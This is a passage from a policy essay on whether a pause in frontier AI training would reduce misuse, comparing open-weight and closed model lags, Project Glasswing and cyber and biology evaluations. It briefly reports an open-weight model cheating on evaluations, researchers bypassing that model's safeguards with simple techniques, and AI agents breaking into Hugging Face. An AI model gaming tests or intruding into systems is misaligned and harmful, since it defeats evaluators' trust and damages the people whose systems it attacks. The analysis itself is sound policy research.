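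The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more sceptical of restrictions. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that restricting access gains a few months at most, because open-weight models and paid access to closed ones are already so close to the frontier. For a longer delay, a government would need powers over which models people may publish, and perhaps over research. They would rather put the effort into resilience, and they cite the automated tools that for years have searched software for flaws far faster than any human can. Anyone could download these tools, yet they came to be used mainly for defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. They don't claim that such transitions are painless; in the early years of the internet,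 15-year-olds brought down some of the biggest websites.

### Safeguards outside the model

Some defenders of open models argue that safeguards can also be placed outside the model. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Ben Brooks concedes that developers have little control over weights they have published, but argues that a person needs more than a model to do serious harm. Banks can block payments, social media companies can take down content, security firms can fix vulnerabilities, and suppliers of fertiliser or synthetic DNA can control who buys from them. Companies that build products on a model can also filter users' requests.

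Brooks would therefore allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only when there is good evidence of a risk that less drastic measures can't reduce. Otherwise, he argues, everyone will depend on a few companies for an essential technology. If necessary, he would accept a rule requiring developers to get outside tests before release, share the results with government institutes and document their decision. Such a rule partly answers the objection that good evidence about an open-weight model may come only after it is too late to withdraw the model.

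These other safeguards work much better against some attacks than others. Nobody filters the requests of a person who runs downloaded weights on their own machine. The hospital attack needs no fertiliser or DNA, so stopping it is mostly up to security firms and the hospital itself, and Kapoor and Narayanan count hospitals among the places with poor defences. Someone who wants to make a pathogen, however, must obtain materials and equipment, which suppliers can refuse to sell them however good the model is. Brooks also wrote in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage. That claim is out of date for hacking, given what Anthropic's and OpenAI's closed models did in 2026.

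### What a pause could still add

Even if a capability is certain to spread, it may not spread soon. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that where performance has a limit, controls on compute delay progress but don't cap it permanently. They add that the delay could be long, and longer still if the leaders keep their methods secret, though small developers catch up eventually as long as shared progress doesn't stop entirely. Many supporters of a pause want only a delay. Kapoor and Narayanan's "few months" is today's lag behind closed models, so it doesn't measure how long followers would take to reach a capability that no leader had shown them.

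Toner supports keeping new frontier models private while open equivalents follow months or years later, and says that delaying open releases by a year or two to give defenders time is close to her own view. But she rejects a permanent regime against misuse. The argument for adaptation buffers is therefore compatible with a temporary pause, provided that the pause lengthens the buffer.

A pause would often only postpone the window defenders have to prepare, not lengthen it. In the example of the bank attack, a two-year pause that also held back followers would delay both the closed and the open-weight model, leaving defenders the same eight months between the two. If experts could already see the capability coming, defenders would gain two years of useful preparation. If it surprised everyone, they would still have only eight months, though perhaps with better general security. A pause that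 began once the closed model existed could lengthen the window, but only if it slowed the followers, and a frontier pause does little to slow a follower that is copying something it can see.

A longer window doesn't necessarily delay misuse either. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a safe developer could gain time for safety research by investing faster, because it would then encounter dangerous capabilities long before small developers did. In their model, faster investment makes these capabilities appear earlier but doesn't change the date when a $1,000 budget is enough to reach them. A frontier pause would delay their first appearance, but the date for small budgets would still be the same if shared progress continued at the same rate without the leaders, as assumed in their model.

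Supporters of preparation acknowledge that it can fail. Toner is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, and she notes that a new technique could suddenly make models people already have much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act against smoking after the harm was widely understood. Some damage may also be permanent, with no second chance to adapt. A longer window helps little if governments don't use it, and Kapoor and Narayanan call governments' record on resilience underwhelming. They blame a US government that struggles to pass laws, fund programmes and coordinate its agencies.

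They reply that restriction depends on a single barrier. One breakthrough that makes training much cheaper would remove it, and the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared. That is a good argument for preparing, but it counts against a pause only if pausing makes governments prepare less. Pausing might have that effect, since a barrier that seems to work makes other spending look less urgent, but they offer no evidence that it would. A government could also pause and prepare at the same time, at least where the pause costs little.

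People disagree least about harms that nobody knows how to defend against. Heim and Pilz write in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that governments may sometimes be right to "buy time" by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute, and should prepare early to delay capabilities that strongly favour attackers. They worry most about biology, because even a very good model may not find a cure for a biological agent designed with a weaker one. A frontier pause could help there if the danger came from large general-purpose models, as Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities will. But they note that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, and that similar tools could play a crucial part in developing biological weapons. That is a hundredth of the training compute at which even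 MIRI's treaty would begin to require approval.

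## The case that a pause would help attackers more than defenders

A frontier pause might also make misuse worse. The companies with the best hacking models can choose who uses them, and since April 2026 some have given maintainers of important software first access to new models. Attackers have to get around the safeguards on closed models or use open-weight ones, which are some months behind. If the leading developers pause and the developers behind them don't, attackers' tools will keep improving while defenders' stay the same.

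### How the lead runs out

In the bank attack example, the closed model is due in month 3 and the open-weight one in month 11. Without a pause, the banks could use the eight months between the two releases to find and fix the flaws that the closed model can exploit.

Suppose the leaders pause today for two years while the followers carry on at full speed. At the start, the banks' best model is eight months ahead of anything the gang can download. The lead shrinks to four months by month 4 and is gone by month 8. In month 11, a follower publishes the first model that can bring down a bank, and the banks and the gang get access to it on the same day.

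The result is different if followers slow down once they have nobody to learn from. At half speed, they would catch up in month 16 and publish the dangerous model in month 22, eleven months later than without a pause. The banks would still lose their eight months with a stronger model, but they would gain eleven more months to prepare with the models they have. They would be better off only if they need the extra time more than they need better tools.

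### Careless developers and stored compute

In 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause on training models stronger than GPT-4, Nora Belrose predicted in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a realistic pause would leave out some countries, and that the developers who carried on would be less careful than those who stopped. She expected governments outside the pause to invest more in AI to get ahead during it. The researchers who cared least about safety would work for laboratories in those countries, perhaps remotely, and illegal projects would rent computers abroad. Belrose was mainly worried about losing control of AI, but her argument also applies to misuse.

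Favaro and Clark's warning about the least cautious developers is the 2026 version of this argument, and some evidence now suggests that followers are less careful. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was set, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

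A pause could put a company like Z.ai in the lead, even though it would not make Z.ai any less careful. A new dangerous capability would then first appear in a model anyone can download. Belrose's predictions about money and staff are more worrying. If researchers and investors moved from the paused companies to the followers, the followers would speed up, and the gang might get its model before month 11, in which case the pause would bring misuse forward.

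The second argument is about stored compute, often called a hardware overhang. Most proposals for a pause would let companies keep designing and making chips. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every 2.5 years, so a dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. When the pause ended, developers could use all of that added computing power at once, and capabilities would jump.

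Over two years, better chips alone would give a factor of only about 1.7, but companies also buy more chips every year. Gundlach and colleagues use growth rates of 3.57-fold a year for spending and 1.4-fold for hardware. At those rates, a developer that kept buying chips through a two-year pause could then start a training run about 25 times as large as its last one. It would have reached roughly that size without the pause, so the stored compute wouldn't make any capability arrive earlier, but it could make several arrive together. If the bank attack would otherwise have become possible in month 3 and an attack on the power grid in month 15, both might become possible soon after month 24, and defenders would have to deal with them at the same time.

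Governments could reduce the jump by lifting the pause in stages, or by limiting chips as well as training. Belrose doubted that they would lift it in stages, because pressure to end it quickly would grow as other countries caught up. Companies that can't train new models might also buy far fewer chips.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the best real example of a defensive head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that the company would not offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because the model was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic instead gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to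 $100 million of free use.

In June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access.

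Before the launch, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in an operating system known for its security. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the partners then found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, by Anthropic's count. The count comes from a survey of only some of the partners, and Anthropic thinks the true effect is at least five times as large.

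Companies that own their code could fix it quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Fixes came much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), the company had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers by late May, and they had patched 75 of them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

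Progress since then looks poor. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck went through Anthropic's public list of findings in open-source code. At the start of November, the list had 37,966 entries, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Since early September, it had grown by almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because in May Anthropic had checked or reported only a small part of the list, and the list leaves out what partners fixed in their own products. But outsiders can't count those fixes. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained about this in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, writing that Anthropic wants people to trust it without seeing the details.

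Garrity also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and concluded that the company had exaggerated the danger. That could be right, but the low number could also mean that people fixed the important flaws in time, which was the purpose of the project.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished finding a flaw from turning a known flaw into a working attack. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of the second skill, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

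The gain in finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 organisations with access to the model recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but they were also spending much more to look for them. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage here was probably that it raised fewer false alarms overall and better judged which flaws were serious. Epoch AI still thought that if such models became widely available, people would have to patch much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

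An attacker needs a working attack, while a defender mostly needs to know where the flaw is, though a working attack helps confirm that the flaw is real. The best-established part of the jump, the ability to produce working attacks, is therefore worth more to attackers, so Glasswing may have done more good by keeping the model from criminals than by giving it to the partners.

### How long the head start lasted

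In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models similar to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, but it took less than four. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking skills, in mid-August. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that only trusted partners could use it at first. Z.ai had released it more widely by the end of September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In simulated tests, they used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

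So the public head start lasted five months or a little more, and many partners had used the model for several weeks before the launch. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a less dramatic estimate, putting GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. That points to early 2026, before Mythos Preview came out, so some of the lead may have remained in September.

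Anthropic, meanwhile, released Mythos 5 in June, which Epoch AI judged modestly better at hacking, and by October vetted security teams could apply to use Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic had stopped training in April and Z.ai had continued, GLM-5.3 would have eliminated most or all of the partners' advantage by the autumn. This is good evidence that a defensive lead needs renewing every few months. It is weaker evidence about a pause, because nobody knows how good GLM-5.3 would have been if the leading companies had stopped training.

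### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Being first may have mattered more in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies informed the US government, restricted access to the findings, and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

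In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) could describe improved attacks on two algorithms publicly because neither attack affected any system in use.

Switching to post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers, protects against the new weaknesses because those standards rely on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching in several years but now aim for the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

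This is a very good example for opponents of a pause. The weaknesses had always been there, and two companies found them independently within months, so other developers with equally strong models would probably find them too. If both companies had paused before training those models, the first person to find a weakness might have been someone using a follower's model, with no reason to warn anybody. The statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

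The discovery also created new risks, because a thief could now steal the methods and every attacker knows there are weaknesses to find. Defenders already have the replacement and don't need a stronger model to install it. Two rich companies with advance warning still need until 2027 to finish, and most organisations will probably take longer. A pause that began now would not delay this work, and it would give defenders more time if it slowed the followers who might rediscover the weaknesses.

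### Better tools or more time

People who favour a pause can reply that defenders would keep the tools they have. Existing models can find far more flaws than people have fixed. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses in 2026, the company's customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. They patched faster than open-source maintainers mainly because they were fixing their own code.

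A stronger model would find more flaws and add them to the same queue. In October, Anthropic conceded in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (2026) that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough, although finding vulnerabilities was easier than ever. Later that month, developers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began calling it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert saw the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working, but expected the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

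Stronger models might also help clear the queue. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches. But The Hacker News points out that patches written by AI can introduce new flaws, so somebody has to review them. The owners of the affected computers then have to install them, and a better model does little to help when an owner, such as a hospital, can't take its systems offline that month.

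This favours time over tools, at least for software that people already use. But extra time helps only if attackers' models improve more slowly during it. In August, Anthropic, OpenAI and more than 100 other companies said in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes the letter's name for this period, "the defenders' window". If followers kept up their pace during a frontier pause, the window would close on the same date as without one, and defenders would have older tools for the last part of it.

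Developers can also give defenders a head start without pausing training, by delaying a model's general release. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI did something similar with Astra in September, at first giving only trusted testers access to the model's strongest hacking abilities.

A company can even sell one model with different safeguards for different customers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for vetted security teams. On 50 hacking tasks, the safeguards blocked ordinary users of Claude Opus 5.5 at the first request on every task. Teams approved to test systems by attacking them were never blocked, and the model completed 34 of the tasks for them, the same number as with no safeguards.

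A release delay slows followers only by keeping them from distilling the model, and someone might still steal the model. But developers could combine a delay with a pause by finishing a new model, giving it only to defenders and then stopping training. Defenders would start the pause with a longer lead, although they would still lose it if followers kept advancing.

### Open models in defenders' hands

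Glasswing had about 200 members after the June expansion. Their fixes protect far more people, since many members write software that others rely on. But Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Most of that larger group can't get the strongest closed models without the safeguards that block security work. In the test of 50 tasks, 46 were blocked even for vetted teams with the lowest level of access. For these defenders, a good open-weight model may be more useful than a better closed one.

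Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, makes this case from his company's experience. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Delangue argues that a system that stops one attack can then fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated and thinks nobody should publish the weights of models with dangerous capabilities. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

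Delangue's business depends on open models, but his example is real, and Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. The defence Delangue describes works best for an organisation with skilled staff who can put a new model to use during an attack. Hugging Face has such staff but most hospitals don't, so Papadatos is probably right that a model available to everyone would help a hospital's attackers before it helped the hospital.

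If Delangue is right about defenders in general, they would keep benefiting from every model the followers publish, so a frontier pause would be less dangerous than the lost-lead argument implies. If Papadatos is right, defenders need either a lead or a delay, and a frontier pause provides a delay only if followers slow down.

### Software and biology

A software company that learns of a flaw can offer every customer a patch within days. Many will install it late, but once they do, no attacker can use that flaw against them, however strong the attacker's model. The model that finds the flaw can also help fix it. Early access to a strong model is therefore very valuable to software defenders, and a pause that let open-weight models catch up could do real harm to software security.

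Defenders in biology have no equivalent of a software patch. Someone who uses a model to discover how a new pathogen might spread has identified a threat, but hasn't made anyone immune to it. Covid-19 vaccines were developed in record time, yet Britain and the United States first authorised them about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Moderna had designed its vaccine within days. Testing and manufacturing took most of the remaining time, and a better model would have shortened them much less than it could shorten the design. The protective equipment and DNA screening that Toner suggests require factories, budgets and laws, not a new AI model.

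A year's delay is therefore more useful against a pandemic than against hacking, and defenders in biology lose less if their own models stop improving during that year. Cryptography is in between, because the replacement already exists but every organisation still has to install it. A government that feared biological attacks most could reasonably accept a frontier pause that shrank defenders' lead in software, provided the pause delayed the models that would help someone make a pathogen.

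## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The timing in all these arguments depends on the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. The bank example assumed eight months. Published estimates range from three to ten months, partly because researchers test different skills and partly because open-weight models do better on public tests than on private ones.

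### Starting and stopping the clock

Researchers can measure the lag using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score models. They mark levels on the benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and measure the time between the first closed model passing each level and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model that reasons at length before answering, on 12 September 2024, and it passed new levels on several benchmarks. The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which passed many of the same levels, on 20 January 2025. The lag at those levels was 130 days, or about 4.3 months.

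A strong new open-weight model can match several capability levels at once, even if closed models first reached those levels at different times. When Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, it matched one level that a closed model had first reached about ten months earlier, although the model as a whole was less than ten months behind. The ten months still count as a lag for that level, because only closed models had reached it during that time.

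The method works well only if testers have run all the leading models. If they skip a strong open-weight model, they will overestimate the lag, and if they skip a strong closed one, they will underestimate it. Researchers therefore have to guess whether an untested model would have been the first to reach a given capability level, and exclude that level if they think so.

Cases where open-weight models have already caught up give a backward-looking lag, which is how far back one has to go to find a closed model no better than today's best open-weight one. Calculating the effect of a pause requires the forward-looking lag, which is the time until an open-weight model matches a capability that a closed model has just gained or will soon gain. Nobody can measure that yet, because open-weight models haven't caught up on those capabilities.

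The backward-looking and forward-looking lags can differ a good deal. Suppose closed models reach one hacking skill in January and a harder one in April, and an open-weight model matches the first in June. The backward-looking lag is then five months. If open-weight developers need until the following February to match the harder skill, the forward-looking lag from April is ten months, which nobody could have known from the June figures. Sorting the results by the closed model's release date doesn't solve this, because recent lags would look too short when only the skills that open-weight models matched quickly have a lag to measure. Using past lags to assess a pause therefore assumes that the next capability will take about as long to match as the last ones did.

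### General ability

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale to compare models over time. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 points. In May 2026, it found that the lag had averaged four months, or 8 points, since January.

That increase is small compared with the uncertainty. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, but its uncertainty range was 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). Individual models could also be further behind than the average. By central scores, GPT-5 had passed Kimi K2.5's level almost six months before Kimi K2.5 came out, and Gemini 3 Pro had passed Kimi K2.6's level five months before Kimi K2.6 did. Gaps in months are easier to compare than gaps in points, because Epoch AI re-estimates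 the scale as it adds results. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 144 in the October table and 147 in the May one, while GPT-5 stayed at 150.

A 2026 comparison, which used the clock method to collect about 110 lags across 17 benchmarks, gives a longer estimate. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can look up, and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions the testers mostly keep secret. In both groups, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek R1 and has grown since. The growth is probably real, because the two groups share no benchmarks.

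The most likely reason for the difference is that developers train their models, intentionally or not, on public test questions or very similar ones. Closed developers do this too, but open-weight developers seem to gain more from it. The lag on ordinary work might be longer still, because large closed developers have more varied data and more business customers to learn from.

The private figure could also be too high. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and these companies sometimes serve the models badly. OpenAI had some access to FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and this may have let closed models reach given scores earlier than they otherwise would have. Testers tend to run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky score.

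Even for a single model, the measured gap depends heavily on the test. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares GLM-5.2 with three closed American models. On a public set of hard school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and the closed models scored between 97.1% and 100%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 performed well below even the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written itself and no developer could have trained on.

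A test can't reveal a gap between models that all score close to 100%. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so it is a mistake to measure all models with one fixed set of benchmarks.

For its overall figure, CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, from which models solved which tasks. On its scale, a lead of *d* points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by

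10^(*d*/400).

A model with an even chance of solving a task would solve it about ten times in eleven if it scored 400 points higher. GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, was about level with GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025. Its overall lag was therefore six months, which is between Epoch AI's average and the lag on private benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two newer findings. One, from September 2026, is a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test using photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The other, from August 2025, is that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Someone with only a gaming computer may therefore have to wait longer than someone who can rent a server.

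Closed frontier models have improved quickly since Epoch AI estimated the lag at four months. GPT-5.5 scored 158 in April. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, more than the earlier trend predicted. Open-weight developers have also released much stronger models, so the general lag could have grown or shrunk.

### Hacking

In July 2026 AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and cryptography. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 suit experts with more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of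 difficulty, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier.

The second test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

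AISI estimates from these results that open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months. In its earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. AISI is less confident in the network result because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

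CAISI found a gap close to AISI's. It tested GLM-5.2 on 285 hacking puzzles and on ExploitBench, where a model has to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In overall cyber ability, GLM-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

Lyptus Research, a safety research group, instead measured how long a task can be, in human working time, before models fail at it. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months on this measure. The length of tasks the best models could complete had also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the best open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones.

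Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it was better at cyber tasks than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best closed models. In the simulated network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. On ExploitBench, it never ran its own code on the target, which the best closed models did for about half of the flaws.

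The two institutes didn't convert this into months, but another test allows a rough estimate. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025 every publicly tested model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks. Closed models solved their first tasks in early 2026 and Kimi K3 solved its first by the summer, a lag of about half a year or less. Irregular still found the best closed models clearly ahead on the hardest tests.

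In the latest estimate, Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on the cyber index that Epoch AI had also used for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 seems to have been closer to the frontier on building attacks alone. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known Chrome flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On 100 tasks drawn from open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had both scored zero on those tasks.

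The lag for this skill was less than six months, measured from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the wide release of GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3's scores on other tests may also be somewhat too high. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular caught the model cheating in some of its evaluations.

| Measurement | Date of result | Lag in months |
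|---|---|---|
| **General ability** | | |
| Epoch AI, general index | October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, general index | May 2026 | 4 |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 overall | July 2026 | 6 |
| **Hacking** | | |
| AISI, earlier models | 2025 | 6–10 |
| Lyptus Research, length of tasks | 2026 | 5.7 |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | July 2026 | 4–7 |
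| CAISI, GLM-5.2 on cyber | July 2026 | 4 |
| Barry, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6–7 |

### A wider general gap and a narrower cyber gap

The general lag has grown since early 2025, while the cyber lag measured by AISI has shrunk. Both findings could be right. CAISI used the same method to measure both lags for GLM-5.2 and found it six months behind overall but only four months behind on cyber, so the difference between the general and cyber lags can't be entirely due to different evaluators.

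A developer can also concentrate on one field. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically for security work. Hacking suits such training because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Kimi K3 seems to have been the opposite. Cloutier and colleagues rate it highly for paid coding work, but it did poorly at building attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects this with allegations that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's models. The lag in hacking ability may therefore depend on what one or two Chinese companies choose to work on.

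The evidence that the cyber lag has shrunk is rather weak. AISI's 2026 figure comes from two models, and its old and new ranges overlap. The closed models it matched them with all came out by February 2026, before the big jumps in April. Barry's figure for October is longer than the four or five months AISI found on short tasks, but the tests are different, so this doesn't prove that the gap has widened again. The cyber lag probably shortened between 2025 and mid-2026, but there is no good reason to expect it to keep shrinking until it disappears.

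### Unreleased models and weak testing

Most of these comparisons use released models, but closed developers also have stronger unreleased ones. Tech Jack Solutions, in a summary of Epoch AI's May result, notes that the real lag may therefore be more than four months. When an unreleased model gains a dangerous capability, the company can start preparing before the model is public. Outside defenders benefit from this extra time only if the company shares the model or warns them, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the cryptographic weaknesses.

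Weak testing, by contrast, makes open-weight models look further behind than they are. AISI made no special effort to elicit their best performance and thinks its results slightly understate their abilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. Someone who wants to misuse a model has good reason to look for such improvements.

The amount of computation a tester allows can matter even more. In the Lyptus tests, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, and tasks of 10.5 hours with ten million. At one doubling every 5.7 months, the larger budget was worth

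5.7 × log₂(10.5 / 3.1) ≈ 10 months

of progress, which is longer than the lag itself. Testers normally give open and closed models the same budget, but an attacker can spend more on an open one, and it costs less to run. By AISI's estimate, a full-length run in the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A patient attacker could make up part of the lag this way, though extra computation won't necessarily help a model that is stuck, as GLM-5.2 was after step 11.

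### Sudden jumps

AISI warned in July that its estimate of the lag was not a basis for predicting whether open-weight models would match the jumps in capability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Epoch AI had put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the frontier trend. If open-weight developers had continued to follow that trend about five months behind, they would have needed roughly a year to match Mythos Preview.

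Z.ai took less than six months to catch up at building attacks. In July, Kimi K3 failed to use any of the 41 Chrome flaws to run its own code. Within weeks, Z.ai announced a model that could build complete attacks on some of them. On Epoch AI's broader cyber index, however, GLM-5.3 only matched closed models from before Mythos Preview. A frontier lead may therefore last longer in hacking as a whole than in one skill that a follower trains hard. This is only one case, and a calculation should still allow for a jump that takes a year to match.

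### Biology, and the figures to use

None of these evaluators reports a lag for biology. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and measured how often it answered and in how much detail, but did not grade the answers for accuracy. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. But both scores are close to the test's ceiling, and a multiple-choice test is a poor guide to whether a model could help somebody in a laboratory.

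For cyber misuse, a calculation should use a lag of 4 to 7 months, with six as the central value and twelve as a separate case for a large jump. For general ability, 4 to 10 months is more reasonable, with seven as the central value, because the private benchmarks deserve more weight than the public ones but may overstate the gap. The eight months in the bank example is therefore a little long for hacking but not for general ability. For biology, a calculation has to use the general range for now, and any result will be close to a guess. All of these lags come from a period in which the leading developers kept training, so we can use them to estimate when an open-weight model would arrive without a pause, but not during one.

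## Whether open-weight developers would keep advancing and releasing during a pause

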